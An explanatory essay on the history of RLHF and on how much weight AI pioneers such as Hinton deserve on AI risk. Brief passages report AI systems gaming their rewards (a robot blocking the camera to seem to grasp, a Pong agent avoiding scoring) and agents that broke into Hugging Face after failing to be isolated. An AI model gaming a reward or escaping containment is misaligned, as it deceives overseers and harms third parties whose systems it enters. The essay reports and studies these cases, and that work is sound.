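Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, one led by Riad Akrour and the other by Weiwei Cheng. Cheng's group ranked actions by the reward they produced, so the reward had to be known already. Akrour's group instead relied on an expert, who had to compare whole runs of behaviour. The tasks in the Akrour group's later papers were small, and the continuous ones had at most four degrees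 of freedom (roughly, independent ways of moving). In these papers, the researchers built the reward from features they had coded by hand.

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University shortened the runs. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, their system showed an expert pairs of clips, such as a few seconds of riding a simulated bicycle, that began from the same situation. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues did five years later. However, the expert was a program that favoured whichever clip was more like a good policy the researchers had designed, with some random error. Wilson and colleagues had shown that an agent could learn from short comparisons if the judge had a definite standard, but they hadn't tried it with people, who often lack such a standard.

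### The 2017 experiments

Six researchers combined these pieces with large neural networks. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google. Tom Brown did the work at OpenAI but had moved to Google's own AI group by the time the paper appeared. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

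In their system, an agent acted in a simulated world while a person compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour. The person could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent practised against the current reward model, the system sent new pairs of clips to the person, and the reward model learned from the answers. To get the most from each comparison, the researchers trained several reward models and asked about pairs on which those models disagreed. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

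The researchers first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks had scores, which the researchers hid from the agent so that they could use them to check the results. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time.

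With 700 comparisons for each robotics task, the agents did almost as well as agents that could see the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable agent that saw the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, which did not itself raise the score.

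The next experiments taught behaviour for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray say they spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand and got a less elegant one. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it from about 1,300.

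This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale, with a few reservations. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, one author judged two of the robotics tasks, and the authors also judged the backflip and the other new behaviours. The experiments also showed that a reward model can go out of date. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

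The abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues, exists in two versions that give different figures for how much of the agents' behaviour people had to judge. The conference proceedings web page gives "about 0.1%", while the conference paper and the preprint give "less than 1%". Both can be true, but the looser figure is safer because, in the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips of 25 time steps each, or 275,000 steps in a run of 50 million (0.55 per cent). The smaller figure fits the researchers' remark that a separate reward model reduces the human feedback needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about a thousand.

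In a footnote to the preprint, the researchers estimated that each Atari run cost about $36 in human judging, at the American minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. They concluded that there was little point in reducing the labour much further.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) claims less originality than the method's later fame might suggest. It cites Akrour, Wilson, Knox and many others, says that its basic approach has been explored before, and gives its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. In the reviews for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, another called the contribution "rather incremental", and a third expected the paper to get a lot of attention. All three had a point, because a method can be a small step from earlier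 work and still change a great deal once it works on large networks, as happened with backpropagation in 1986.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The method can also be applied to chatbots. A person compares two written answers instead of two clips of a robot, and the reward model scores text. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this move from robots to text in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose the best of four continuations of a text. They also used the drift penalty, which the 2017 experiments didn't need because their agents started out acting at random and had no good behaviour to lose. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, focused on summaries and had people compare them in pairs.

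Long Ouyang and colleagues then applied RLHF to general requests in 2022, and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. In their best-known comparison, contractors hired by OpenAI rated answers to the kind of prompts its customers sent in. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, which had 175 billion. The ratings measured what people liked, which isn't the same as what is true or safe. InstructGPT had also learned from answers written by people before RLHF began, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The result was still striking, because making a model bigger had been the most reliable way to improve it, and this model did better at less than a hundredth of the size.

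OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, in much the same way. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers began to call the method RLHF only around 2021, and in 2017 its creators still used the older vocabulary of preferences.

In 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Others have an AI model make the comparisons in place of people, often according to written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers without using anyone's preferences. Human comparisons remain most useful for things that no program can check, such as tone, tact and when to refuse a request. The large companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of a model's behaviour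 comes from each method. A person who helped create RLHF in 2017 therefore knows one part of how a present-day system is trained very well, but has to learn about the rest from other sources.

### What RLHF takes for granted about preferences

The mathematics of RLHF rests on ideas about people that its creators took from other fields. Lambert and colleagues list the ideas that people have preferences and goals, that somebody can measure these and express them as numbers, and that a higher number means better behaviour. The idea of weighing a good by its probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Jeremy Bentham thought that everything in life could be weighed as pleasure or pain. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as if maximising the average value of a numerical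 score, which economists call utility.

One of the theorem's conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Real people sometimes break this rule. Their preferences also shift over time and depend on how the options look on a screen. Some economists doubt that preferences exist at all except as a convenient way of describing choices. RLHF fits a score to people's choices whether or not those choices meet the theorem's conditions.

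Combining different people's preferences is harder still. Suppose half of the judges strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one. A reward model given only the prompt and the answers fits their choices best by giving the two answers equal rewards and predicting a 50 per cent chance that a judge will prefer each one. It would do the same if none of the judges cared either way. Now suppose three equal groups of judges rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every judge is consistent, but no set of rewards can reproduce all three majorities, and the best fit again gives all the answers equal rewards. Economists have long known about such cycles, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

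The third stage of RLHF has a different origin, with techniques drawn largely from control theory, the field in which Kelley and Bryson worked on flight paths. Engineers in that field can usually define success, for instance as using the least fuel, so a higher reward means a better flight. In RLHF, a higher score from the reward model does not guarantee a better answer. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human judges only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two answers.

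Even so, RLHF's crude average of many people's tastes may be good enough for a chatbot that writes emails, and InstructGPT's judges clearly liked the results. The crudeness matters more if someone treats the reward as a measure of human values and relies on it for safety. Whether that is reasonable depends on questions about preference and welfare that economists and philosophers have studied for much longer than RLHF's creators have.

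### A method meant to make AI safer

Amodei, Christiano and Ray opened OpenAI's June 2017 announcement by writing that one step towards safe AI would be to stop relying on people to write goals for machines, because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". They described the work as a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team and invited readers interested in such problems to apply for a job. Because the announcement was also a recruiting notice, it isn't neutral evidence of the researchers' motives, but the scientific paper's introduction gives the same reason, citing recent worries that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours.

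Amodei and Christiano had already been working on those worries. In 2016, a year before the backflip experiments, they and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2017 work was motivated partly by safety and partly by the hope of extending reinforcement learning to tasks it couldn't yet handle. In their announcement, the researchers acknowledged the method's limits, describing a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People still disagree about whether RLHF has made AI safer on balance.

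RLHF's creators are easier to identify than backpropagation's. Akrour's and Cheng's groups have the best claim to having first derived reinforcement learning from preferences, and Knox and Stone have nearly as strong a claim. Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg and Amodei made it work with deep networks, and Ouyang and his colleagues made it widely usable. Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and all three papers that extended the method to language models, so he saw it develop from simulated robots into the direct ancestor of ChatGPT, whereas nobody followed backpropagation all the way from Kelley's flight paths to Hinton's family trees.

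This makes some creators of RLHF better sources on risk than inventors of training methods necessarily are. They had read and written about how AI might go wrong, designed a method with that in mind, and seen some of its effects in practice. But they were worried before they invented RLHF, so their concern can't have come simply from inventing it. If Christiano or Amodei deserves special attention on the dangers of AI, it is largely because he has studied them.

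## The case that creators deserve special weight

Supporters can give four reasons for listening to creators. Creators have inside knowledge of what they made. Decades of practice have trained their judgement. They were right about neural networks when most of their field was wrong. Some of them are also warning against their own life's work, which people don't do lightly. Interviewers tend to treat these reasons as one, but each depends on a different premise and applies to different kinds of risk.

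### Knowing by making

In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that the true and the made are the same, so people fully know only what they have made. He thought people could prove theorems in geometry because they construct the figures themselves, whereas only God fully knows nature, because God made it. Vico was attacking René Descartes, who looked for certainty in clear thinking. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* says that, for Vico, knowledge is more about making than speculating.

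The idea was older than Vico. *Synthetic Epistemology and Ontology* points out that Galileo set his dialogues on a new science in the Arsenal of Venice, a shipyard, because he thought shipbuilders could teach him more about materials than philosophers' books. Early in the dialogues, one speaker recalls asking an old workman why a large ship needs heavier supports at its launch than a small one. The workman said the large ship might otherwise break under its own weight. This is a strong case for makers, since the builders knew of a danger that grows with size before scholars could explain it. But the workman knew about the danger from launching ships, and the inventor of the hull may not have known about it.

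In *What a maker's knowledge could be*, the philosopher Floridi (2016) asks what is special about a maker's knowledge. In his example, Alice moves a pawn in a chess game, and her opponent Bob sees the move and reports it to Carol in another room. All three have the same true information. Alice differs from Bob only in how she can account for it. Bob knows where the pawn is because he looked, while Alice knows because she put it there. Similarly, if Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee, she knows it is sweetened without tasting it.

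On Floridi's account, a maker doesn't have more information than a careful observer, since Bob can find out that Alice sugared the coffee by tasting it. Alice's advantage is also limited to what she did. Putting the sugar in doesn't tell her whether Bob will like it or what it will do to his teeth. Similarly, a network's developers know which loss they chose and which data they supplied without inspecting the network, but they have to test it, as anyone else would, to find out whether it lies.

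Unlike Vico, Plato thought that the flute player, rather than the flute maker, knows whether a flute is good. Floridi (2011), in *A defence of constructionism*, argues that the maker's kind of knowledge should at least complement the user's. He says people know a thing when they can build it and can fit what they learn into an account of it. Developers can build trained models, but how well they can account for them is disputed. Plato's point is strongest on societal risk, because teachers, employers and hospital managers will see effects of AI that its makers never see.

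Amie Thomasson (2003) makes a bolder claim for makers in *Realism and Human Kinds*. She says that everyone could be wrong about what gold is, because its nature doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But if a society accepts that notes from a certain printing office count as money, they do, and the society can't be mistaken about that. Thomasson argues that people also have "certain forms of epistemic privilege" over their own artefacts. As the philosopher Koslicki summarises her view, a chair is the product of a largely successful intention to make a chair, and nobody can have that intention without a substantive idea of what chairs are. So someone who makes chairs can't be badly wrong about what a chair is.

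If Thomasson is right, the creators of RLHF can't be badly wrong about what a reward model is. This is useful because anyone judging technical risk has to compare what the developers intended with what the system does. Her view implies that makers have a privileged grasp of the intention, but not that they have any special knowledge of what the system will do.

The privilege she describes doesn't extend to side effects either, because she follows the philosopher Risto Hilpinen in counting only intended products as artefacts. Workshop scrap isn't an artefact, and a village may not be one if people built its houses and shops without anyone setting out to make a village. Nobody meant OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and mass unemployment caused by AI would be like the village, the result of thousands of firms each trying to do something else. The privilege also belongs only to whoever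 made the particular artefact. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made a training procedure and some small networks, but other people made ChatGPT.

*Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* challenges even this limited privilege. It relies on anti-individualism, the view that what a person's concepts are about depends partly on her surroundings and on how other people use words. For example, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is still thinking about arthritis, though he misunderstands what it is. Someone might likewise intend to make a thing of a certain kind while being wrong about what that kind is. The article concludes that if anti-individualism is true, the makers' privilege is either false or explains nothing. But even if Thomasson is right, her view gives creators authority on what they meant to build and very little on the risk of catastrophe.

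### Judgement from long practice

Hinton calls his estimate a gut feeling, but his defenders can reply that people who work with something for decades often learn to judge it in ways they can't fully explain. If Hinton has learned to judge neural networks this way, his unease is evidence even though he can't derive his number. This argument assumes that the systems and situations he worries about are enough like the ones he has experience with.

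*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, examines this argument for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Each had worked for 30 to 40 years on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Some of their later work is also directly relevant to chatbots. Hinton co-wrote the papers on dropout and layer normalisation, two techniques that the essay says are used in OpenAI's GPT models. Bengio helped bring the attention mechanism to machine translation, a step towards the transformer, the design behind most chatbots.

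Even so, the essay gives them only as much credence as any other expert in deep learning. On the details of the newest models, it ranks them below the researchers who build those models, because it counts only one big paper by any of the three in the previous five years. This seems right, because if practice matters, recent practice on large models should matter most.

Hinton's account of how he changed his mind supports the argument from practice better than the length of his career does. He had long hoped to find a learning method that a brain could plausibly use, and the 1986 paper ended by calling for one. In 2022 he published the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The LessWrong essay's author says, in a discussion below the essay, that this work led Hinton to conclude that backpropagation would be better than any method inspired by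 the brain. Hinton says in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that his view changed when he realised that digital intelligence has something that makes it far superior to biological intelligence, and he then discusses sharing knowledge. Copies of a network can learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) quotes his summary: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

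Few people have tried for as long as Hinton to find something more brain-like that works as well as backpropagation. His failure is evidence about how good backpropagation is, and a reader who hasn't spent decades on the problem has to take some of that evidence on trust. Confino, citing *Wired*, gives a different trigger for Hinton's alarm. A chatbot correctly explained a joke he had made up, which is a test anyone could have run.

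But all this evidence concerns how well machines can learn. To argue that AI could take over, Hinton also needs premises about what very capable systems would try to do and whether people could stop them, and designing learning algorithms doesn't give anyone practice at judging either. Practice also improves judgement only if people find out when they are wrong. Hinton learned that he was wrong about local minima by running the networks, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on human extinction. Long practice is therefore a reason to give creators special weight mainly on technical risk. On catastrophic risk, it is a reason to give them special weight only on how capable AI could become.

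### Having been right before

When Hinton, Bengio and LeCun began their careers, most AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. The LessWrong essay credits the three with backing neural networks anyway, and with persisting through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. The field has since adopted neural networks so completely that *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) criticises its heavy focus on building ever-larger deep learning models.

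The argument from vindication assumes that people who were right against the odds on one question have better judgement on related ones. There is something in this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher in ten has exceptional judgement. When such researchers bet against their field they turn out to be right half the time, and other researchers are right one time in ten. The chance that a vindicated researcher is one of the exceptional ones is then

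0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36

Being vindicated raises the chance from 10 per cent to 36 per cent, which is a large increase, but luck is still the likelier explanation. The three vindicated pioneers' bets were also closer to one independent bet than to three, because LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

The LessWrong essay applies the same reasoning to researchers who backed other methods. It would discount the views of Judea Pearl, who worked on Bayesian networks and is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who worked on genetic algorithms and isn't, because neither approach has come close to what deep learning can do. This rule doesn't favour one side of the debate, but it doesn't settle it, since LeCun was vindicated along with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with them about extinction.

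One of the essay's two objections to giving the pioneers too much credit is that they may have backed neural networks for the wrong reason. Hinton has said he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist, and that symbolic reasoning is clearly not at the core of biological intelligence. But according to the essay, neural networks probably work because they can represent things richly, using long lists of numbers, and their resemblance to brains contributes little.

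A reader replied that the pioneers had copied the brain because it is so capable, and their networks turned out to be capable too. Perhaps brains also work well because of rich representations. The essay's author answered that the pioneers still hadn't worked out from first principles that networks would keep improving with more data and computing power. Both have a point. If copying the brain tends to produce the features that make networks capable, the pioneers weren't merely lucky, even if the resemblance itself wasn't what mattered. But they shouldn't expect to do as well on the next question about AI, which is whether systems unlike brains will be dangerous.

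The other objection is that the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, didn't foresee how fast AI would improve. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* quotes Hinton as saying, "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here." In the *Singju Post* transcript, he says that networks were so primitive 20 or 30 years ago that worrying about them getting smarter than people seemed silly. These admissions count against treating him as an oracle, but they don't suggest that he is a habitual alarmist, because he erred by expecting too little of the technology.

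The essay concludes that anyone who defers to experts on AI risk should give the three pioneers more weight than most other sources, but should give any individual expert less weight on this subject than on most others. It says AI has no real experts like those who predicted the power of the atomic bomb or forecast global warming. The author thinks a friend who was won over by Hinton's warnings changed their views too much. These judgements are compatible, since the best available guide may still be a poor one. However, the case for ranking the pioneers above most other sources is less convincing than the case for caution about experts. The ranking relies on their expertise in deep learning and on their having been right about neural networks, and neither is a reason to rank them above people who have spent years studying the risks themselves.

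Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking, the practice of scoring methods on shared tests, set the stage for deep learning's success. Such tests could show the field that it had underrated neural networks, but no test will settle who is right about extinction before it is too late to act. The pioneers' record is therefore a good reason to take them seriously when they say that networks will soon do something most people think impossible. Being right about that matters for every kind of risk, but it doesn't show whether people will keep the networks under control or use them well.

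### Warning against one's own work

Courts that normally refuse second-hand testimony often admit statements against the speaker's own interest, because they assume people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Hinton's warnings look like such statements. Google had bought his company for $44 million, according to Confino, and he gave up his job there to speak out. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* quotes him telling the BBC that it makes him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", now that it is so dangerous and people aren't taking the dangers seriously enough.

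Hinton gave something up by warning about AI, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The *Indian Express* headline says he regrets his life's work, but the article reports that he doesn't, that he would make the same decisions again, and that he thinks AI "would have been developed without me". He was 75 when he left Google. His warnings have also won him a new audience, and *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) suggests that he may be even more famous for what he did after leaving than for his research.

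If giving a warning goes against the speaker's own interests, that is evidence only that the speaker means it. This applies equally to technical, societal and catastrophic risk, and it helps most when listeners suspect the speaker has something to gain. It doesn't answer Huang's complaint that Hinton's estimate has no scientific basis, because people can sincerely believe a baseless estimate.

Hinton's remark about being a spokesman comes from the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which Creamer (2026), in *BTS*, describes as a film about the origins and dangers of AI. Translations differ on what he thinks he must do with his reputation. In Știrile ProTV's Romanian version he has to use it to the full, but in the Greek of iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* and the Bulgarian of Standart's *Баща на изкуствения интелект видя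 апокалипсис. Нов Чернобил* he has to stake all of it.

The difference matters here because staking his reputation means he could lose it, while he can use it without that risk. He has made at least one prediction that could embarrass him. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* reports that he said in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", by which he meant an AI incident on that scale, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. If nothing like that happens by the end of 2027, he will have been publicly wrong. His estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction puts his reputation at much less risk, because he thinks survival is the most likely outcome.

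### The case in public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Amodei and Legg, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF. LeCun didn't sign. The statement gave no argument, so whatever force it had came from the people who signed it.

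According to the LessWrong essay, critics of the people working on AI risk had often complained that few modern machine learning experts shared those people's views. After Hinton and Bengio spoke up, nobody could reasonably claim that only people who didn't understand the technology were worried. This is a sound use of a creator's testimony, and it doesn't require anyone to accept Hinton's 10 per cent estimate.

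Hinton addressed a briefing for senators, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026. The headline of Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, identifies him by nickname alone. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) introduces him as a Nobel laureate who helped develop the mathematical engine behind today's AI and whose students founded companies like OpenAI. These credentials are reasons to trust him on how networks learn, but none of them bears on what governments should do, which the senators also had to consider.

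In the same month, 22 authors published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement. Readers can examine a paper's reasoning, so it depends less on its authors' standing than a one-sentence statement does.

Hinton has sometimes claimed less for himself than his admirers claim for him. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he says in University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, adding that he is just sounding the alarm. He also doesn't want governments to take the word of AI's makers. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports his proposal for an independent agency like the US agency that approves medicines. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give the agency very good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm.

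## The case that creating a method is the wrong kind of expertise

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against atomic weapons. Later he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) treats him as a warning to experts who make claims outside their field.

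People who oppose giving creators special weight argue that Hinton may be making Pauling's mistake. They say that research on neural networks doesn't equip anyone to tell what AI will do to the world. They can accept that he is a great scientist, and they needn't share Huang's objection that Hinton's number is unscientific.

### When experts cross into other fields

On Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough of the evidence relevant to her field's questions and enough skill to evaluate it. She may look into the questions of a field where she lacks one or both, but she trespasses when she holds confident opinions about them.

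Some trespassing is obvious, as when a chemist prescribes vitamins. It is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. A geologist who answers that question confidently may not notice that she has gone beyond geology.

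Ballantyne argues that an expert who realises she is trespassing has a reason to lower her confidence. The reason is a doubt about how she formed her belief rather than direct evidence that the belief is false. He considers the objection that an expert can ignore other fields when her own evidence is good enough, just as a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can skip a test that takes hours. He answers that an expert who knows a question is hybridized has grounds to doubt that her own field's evidence is good enough.

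She may still have a defence if the other field has nothing useful to offer, as with astrology, if her own field's evidence settles the matter, or if her skills carry over to the other field. Ballantyne thinks experts can rarely rely on any of these defences. An expert usually has to know a field well to dismiss it fairly, and if one field's evidence settled the question, it would be odd for specialists to go on arguing.

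He expects the defence from transferable skills to be the most popular, and he checks it against psychological research. In an experiment from 1941, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But the new task was almost the same as the old one, and skills often fail to transfer to less similar tasks. Brazilian children who calculated correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three quarters of the pupils gave a number.

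Those pupils could add, but nothing in the question showed them that adding was useless. Ballantyne thinks trespassing experts are often in the same position, because they lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes. He therefore wants to see a record of good judgement in the new field before he believes that a skill has carried over.

An expert can avoid trespassing by learning the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. She can also answer only the part of the question that belongs to her own field, or say what follows if specialists in the other field are right. Or she can work with those specialists. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, and suggests that people should never do it alone.

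Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they also think a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, which for them means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously.

### Mass unemployment as a test case

Hinton counts mass unemployment among the dangers of AI. "AI will cause mass unemployment" sounds like a claim about AI, but anyone who wants to establish it needs answers from at least six fields:

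- Machine learning: which tasks AI systems will be able to do, how reliably, and by when.
- Labour economics: whether employers who automate tasks cut jobs or change them, and where displaced workers go.
- Management research: how quickly firms reorganise their work around a new tool.
- Law: which decisions a human being has to make, and who pays when a machine makes a bad one.
- Macroeconomics: whether total spending holds up well enough to create new jobs.
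- Political science: whether governments and trade unions will slow the change down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI halves the hours of human work needed to translate a page. The number of translators' jobs is

jobs = pages ordered × hours per page / hours per job

If a method halves the hours of work per page and customers order as many pages as before, half the jobs disappear. If lower prices lead them to order twice as many, no jobs disappear, and if they order three times as many, agencies have to hire. A creator of a training method may know better than almost anyone how far the hours per page will fall, but he has no such advantage in predicting how many pages people will order, and the number of jobs depends on both.

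By Ballantyne's standards, this creator could properly say that AI will soon do half of a translator's work. He could also say that half of all translators will lose their jobs if demand stays the same. He would be trespassing if he predicted those job losses without the condition about demand.

Assessing the risk of human extinction requires knowledge from even more fields. Hinton told Derbyshire that AI could design biological viruses. His expertise partly covers how good AI will be at designing them, but virologists and epidemiologists know far more about what it would take for a designed virus to cause a pandemic.

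### Cement and emergency exits

Some safety researchers direct the argument at colleagues who think AI is harmless. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts people who play down the risk into types, one of which he calls "Wrong Experts". He argues that most AI researchers specialise in a single branch, such as computer vision or neural networks, and that this doesn't make them experts on safety, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert on cybersecurity.

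The creator of a training method such as backpropagation is rather like the inventor of cement. The method is used in modern AI systems as cement is used in buildings, but people can die in a building fire for reasons that have nothing to do with the cement. Surveys also suggest that many machine learning researchers know little about research on AI safety.

But specialists in emergency exits can demonstrate that they are the right experts by using building codes, records of past fires, and timed evacuation drills. Specialists in AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to study, and their claim to expertise rests largely on having thought about the subject for longer than others have. That thought has some value, but people who choose to study catastrophic risk are often worried about it beforehand, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fire engineers.

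Yampolskiy also writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced of its scientific merits. This is a bad way to identify experts, because if we assume that unconvinced researchers haven't studied enough, the experts left will agree whether or not they are right.

### Harms that depend on institutions

Critics who work on the harms AI already causes apply the argument to the pioneers who are worried about AI. They argue that whether AI hurts people depends mostly on who owns it, who uses it and whom it is used on, and that the pioneers haven't studied any of that.

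The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender wrote about the risks of large language models with two co-authors in a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, the paper says that researchers who make machines imitate people must understand and model the effects on society and on different social groups. An expert on training algorithms can contribute to that, but people who study discrimination, work or language know more about most of it.

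In 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited the paper as evidence of profound risks to humanity. Computing reports that Gebru thought the letter's writers had misunderstood her. She said one of the biggest harms comes from claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence, as the letter did. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complained that the letter repeatedly focused on a speculative future risk instead of a version of the same problem that was already hurting people.

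Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made a more personal objection when Hinton left Google. In an interview with Fast Company, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he hadn't really shown up when Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers. This weakens the argument that Hinton deserves a hearing because he made a sacrifice to give his warning, since others sacrificed more to give theirs and aren't honored with a title like "godfather of AI".

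Bender extended the criticism to companies in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies' alarms are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers. VentureBeat reported that Gebru has compared the constant talk of existential risk to a cyberattack that floods a server with traffic until nobody can use it. The same article quotes the researcher Riedl, who thought that statements by prominent researchers and company leaders were getting outsized attention.

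These critics accuse the pioneers of distracting the public and of not knowing enough about society. Only the second accusation bears on their authority. If Hinton's warnings crowd out news about exploited workers, editors have a reason to give him less space, but he could still be right about the risks. Researchers could measure whether his warnings do crowd out that news.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, concentrate on the second. *AI safety on whose terms?*, their 2023 article in *Science*, describes how AI safety was attracting money from companies and governments while the same companies cut the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson say that the field's technical agenda can't answer critical questions. They argue that only a "sociotechnical approach", which treats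 an AI model as part of a larger system of people and institutions, can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

These arguments cover potential dangers as well as present harms, so saying that extinction matters more does not answer them. Even a catastrophe would require institutions to fail. The Hugging Face attack is a small example. Huang correctly described the failure to isolate the agents as an engineering problem, but someone also has to explain why a company ran such agents before it could contain them. The explanation probably has more to do with competition and oversight than with learning rules.

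The argument also limits what the critics can say. How powerful AI systems are is a technical question, on which Hinton has more relevant expertise than a linguist. Two months after Bender called the companies' claims of power unsubstantiated, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident makes a general dismissal of such claims harder to defend, though it doesn't vindicate everything companies say about their products.

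### Cho's objection to hero scientists

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University objects to the authority of the pioneers, although he is a creator himself. He, Bengio and Dzmitry Bahdanau introduced the attention mechanism to machine translation in 2014. Cho told VentureBeat in 2023 that he had immense respect for Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, his former supervisor. But he thought the press had revived the story of the hero scientist, when thousands of people had in fact built machine learning over decades. He said that open letters about AI always put Hinton and Bengio at the top, and that he had once thought hero stories were harmless fun but now thought they did damage.

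The history of backpropagation supports Cho, since no one person invented it. If many people who disagree with one another share credit for a method, any authority that comes with the credit can't belong to just one of them.

Cho also separated a warning into two judgements, how likely various futures are and how bad each would be, and thought both were partly subjective. A creator may know more than other people about some of the likelihoods, but creating a method gives no special insight into how much a given loss would matter.

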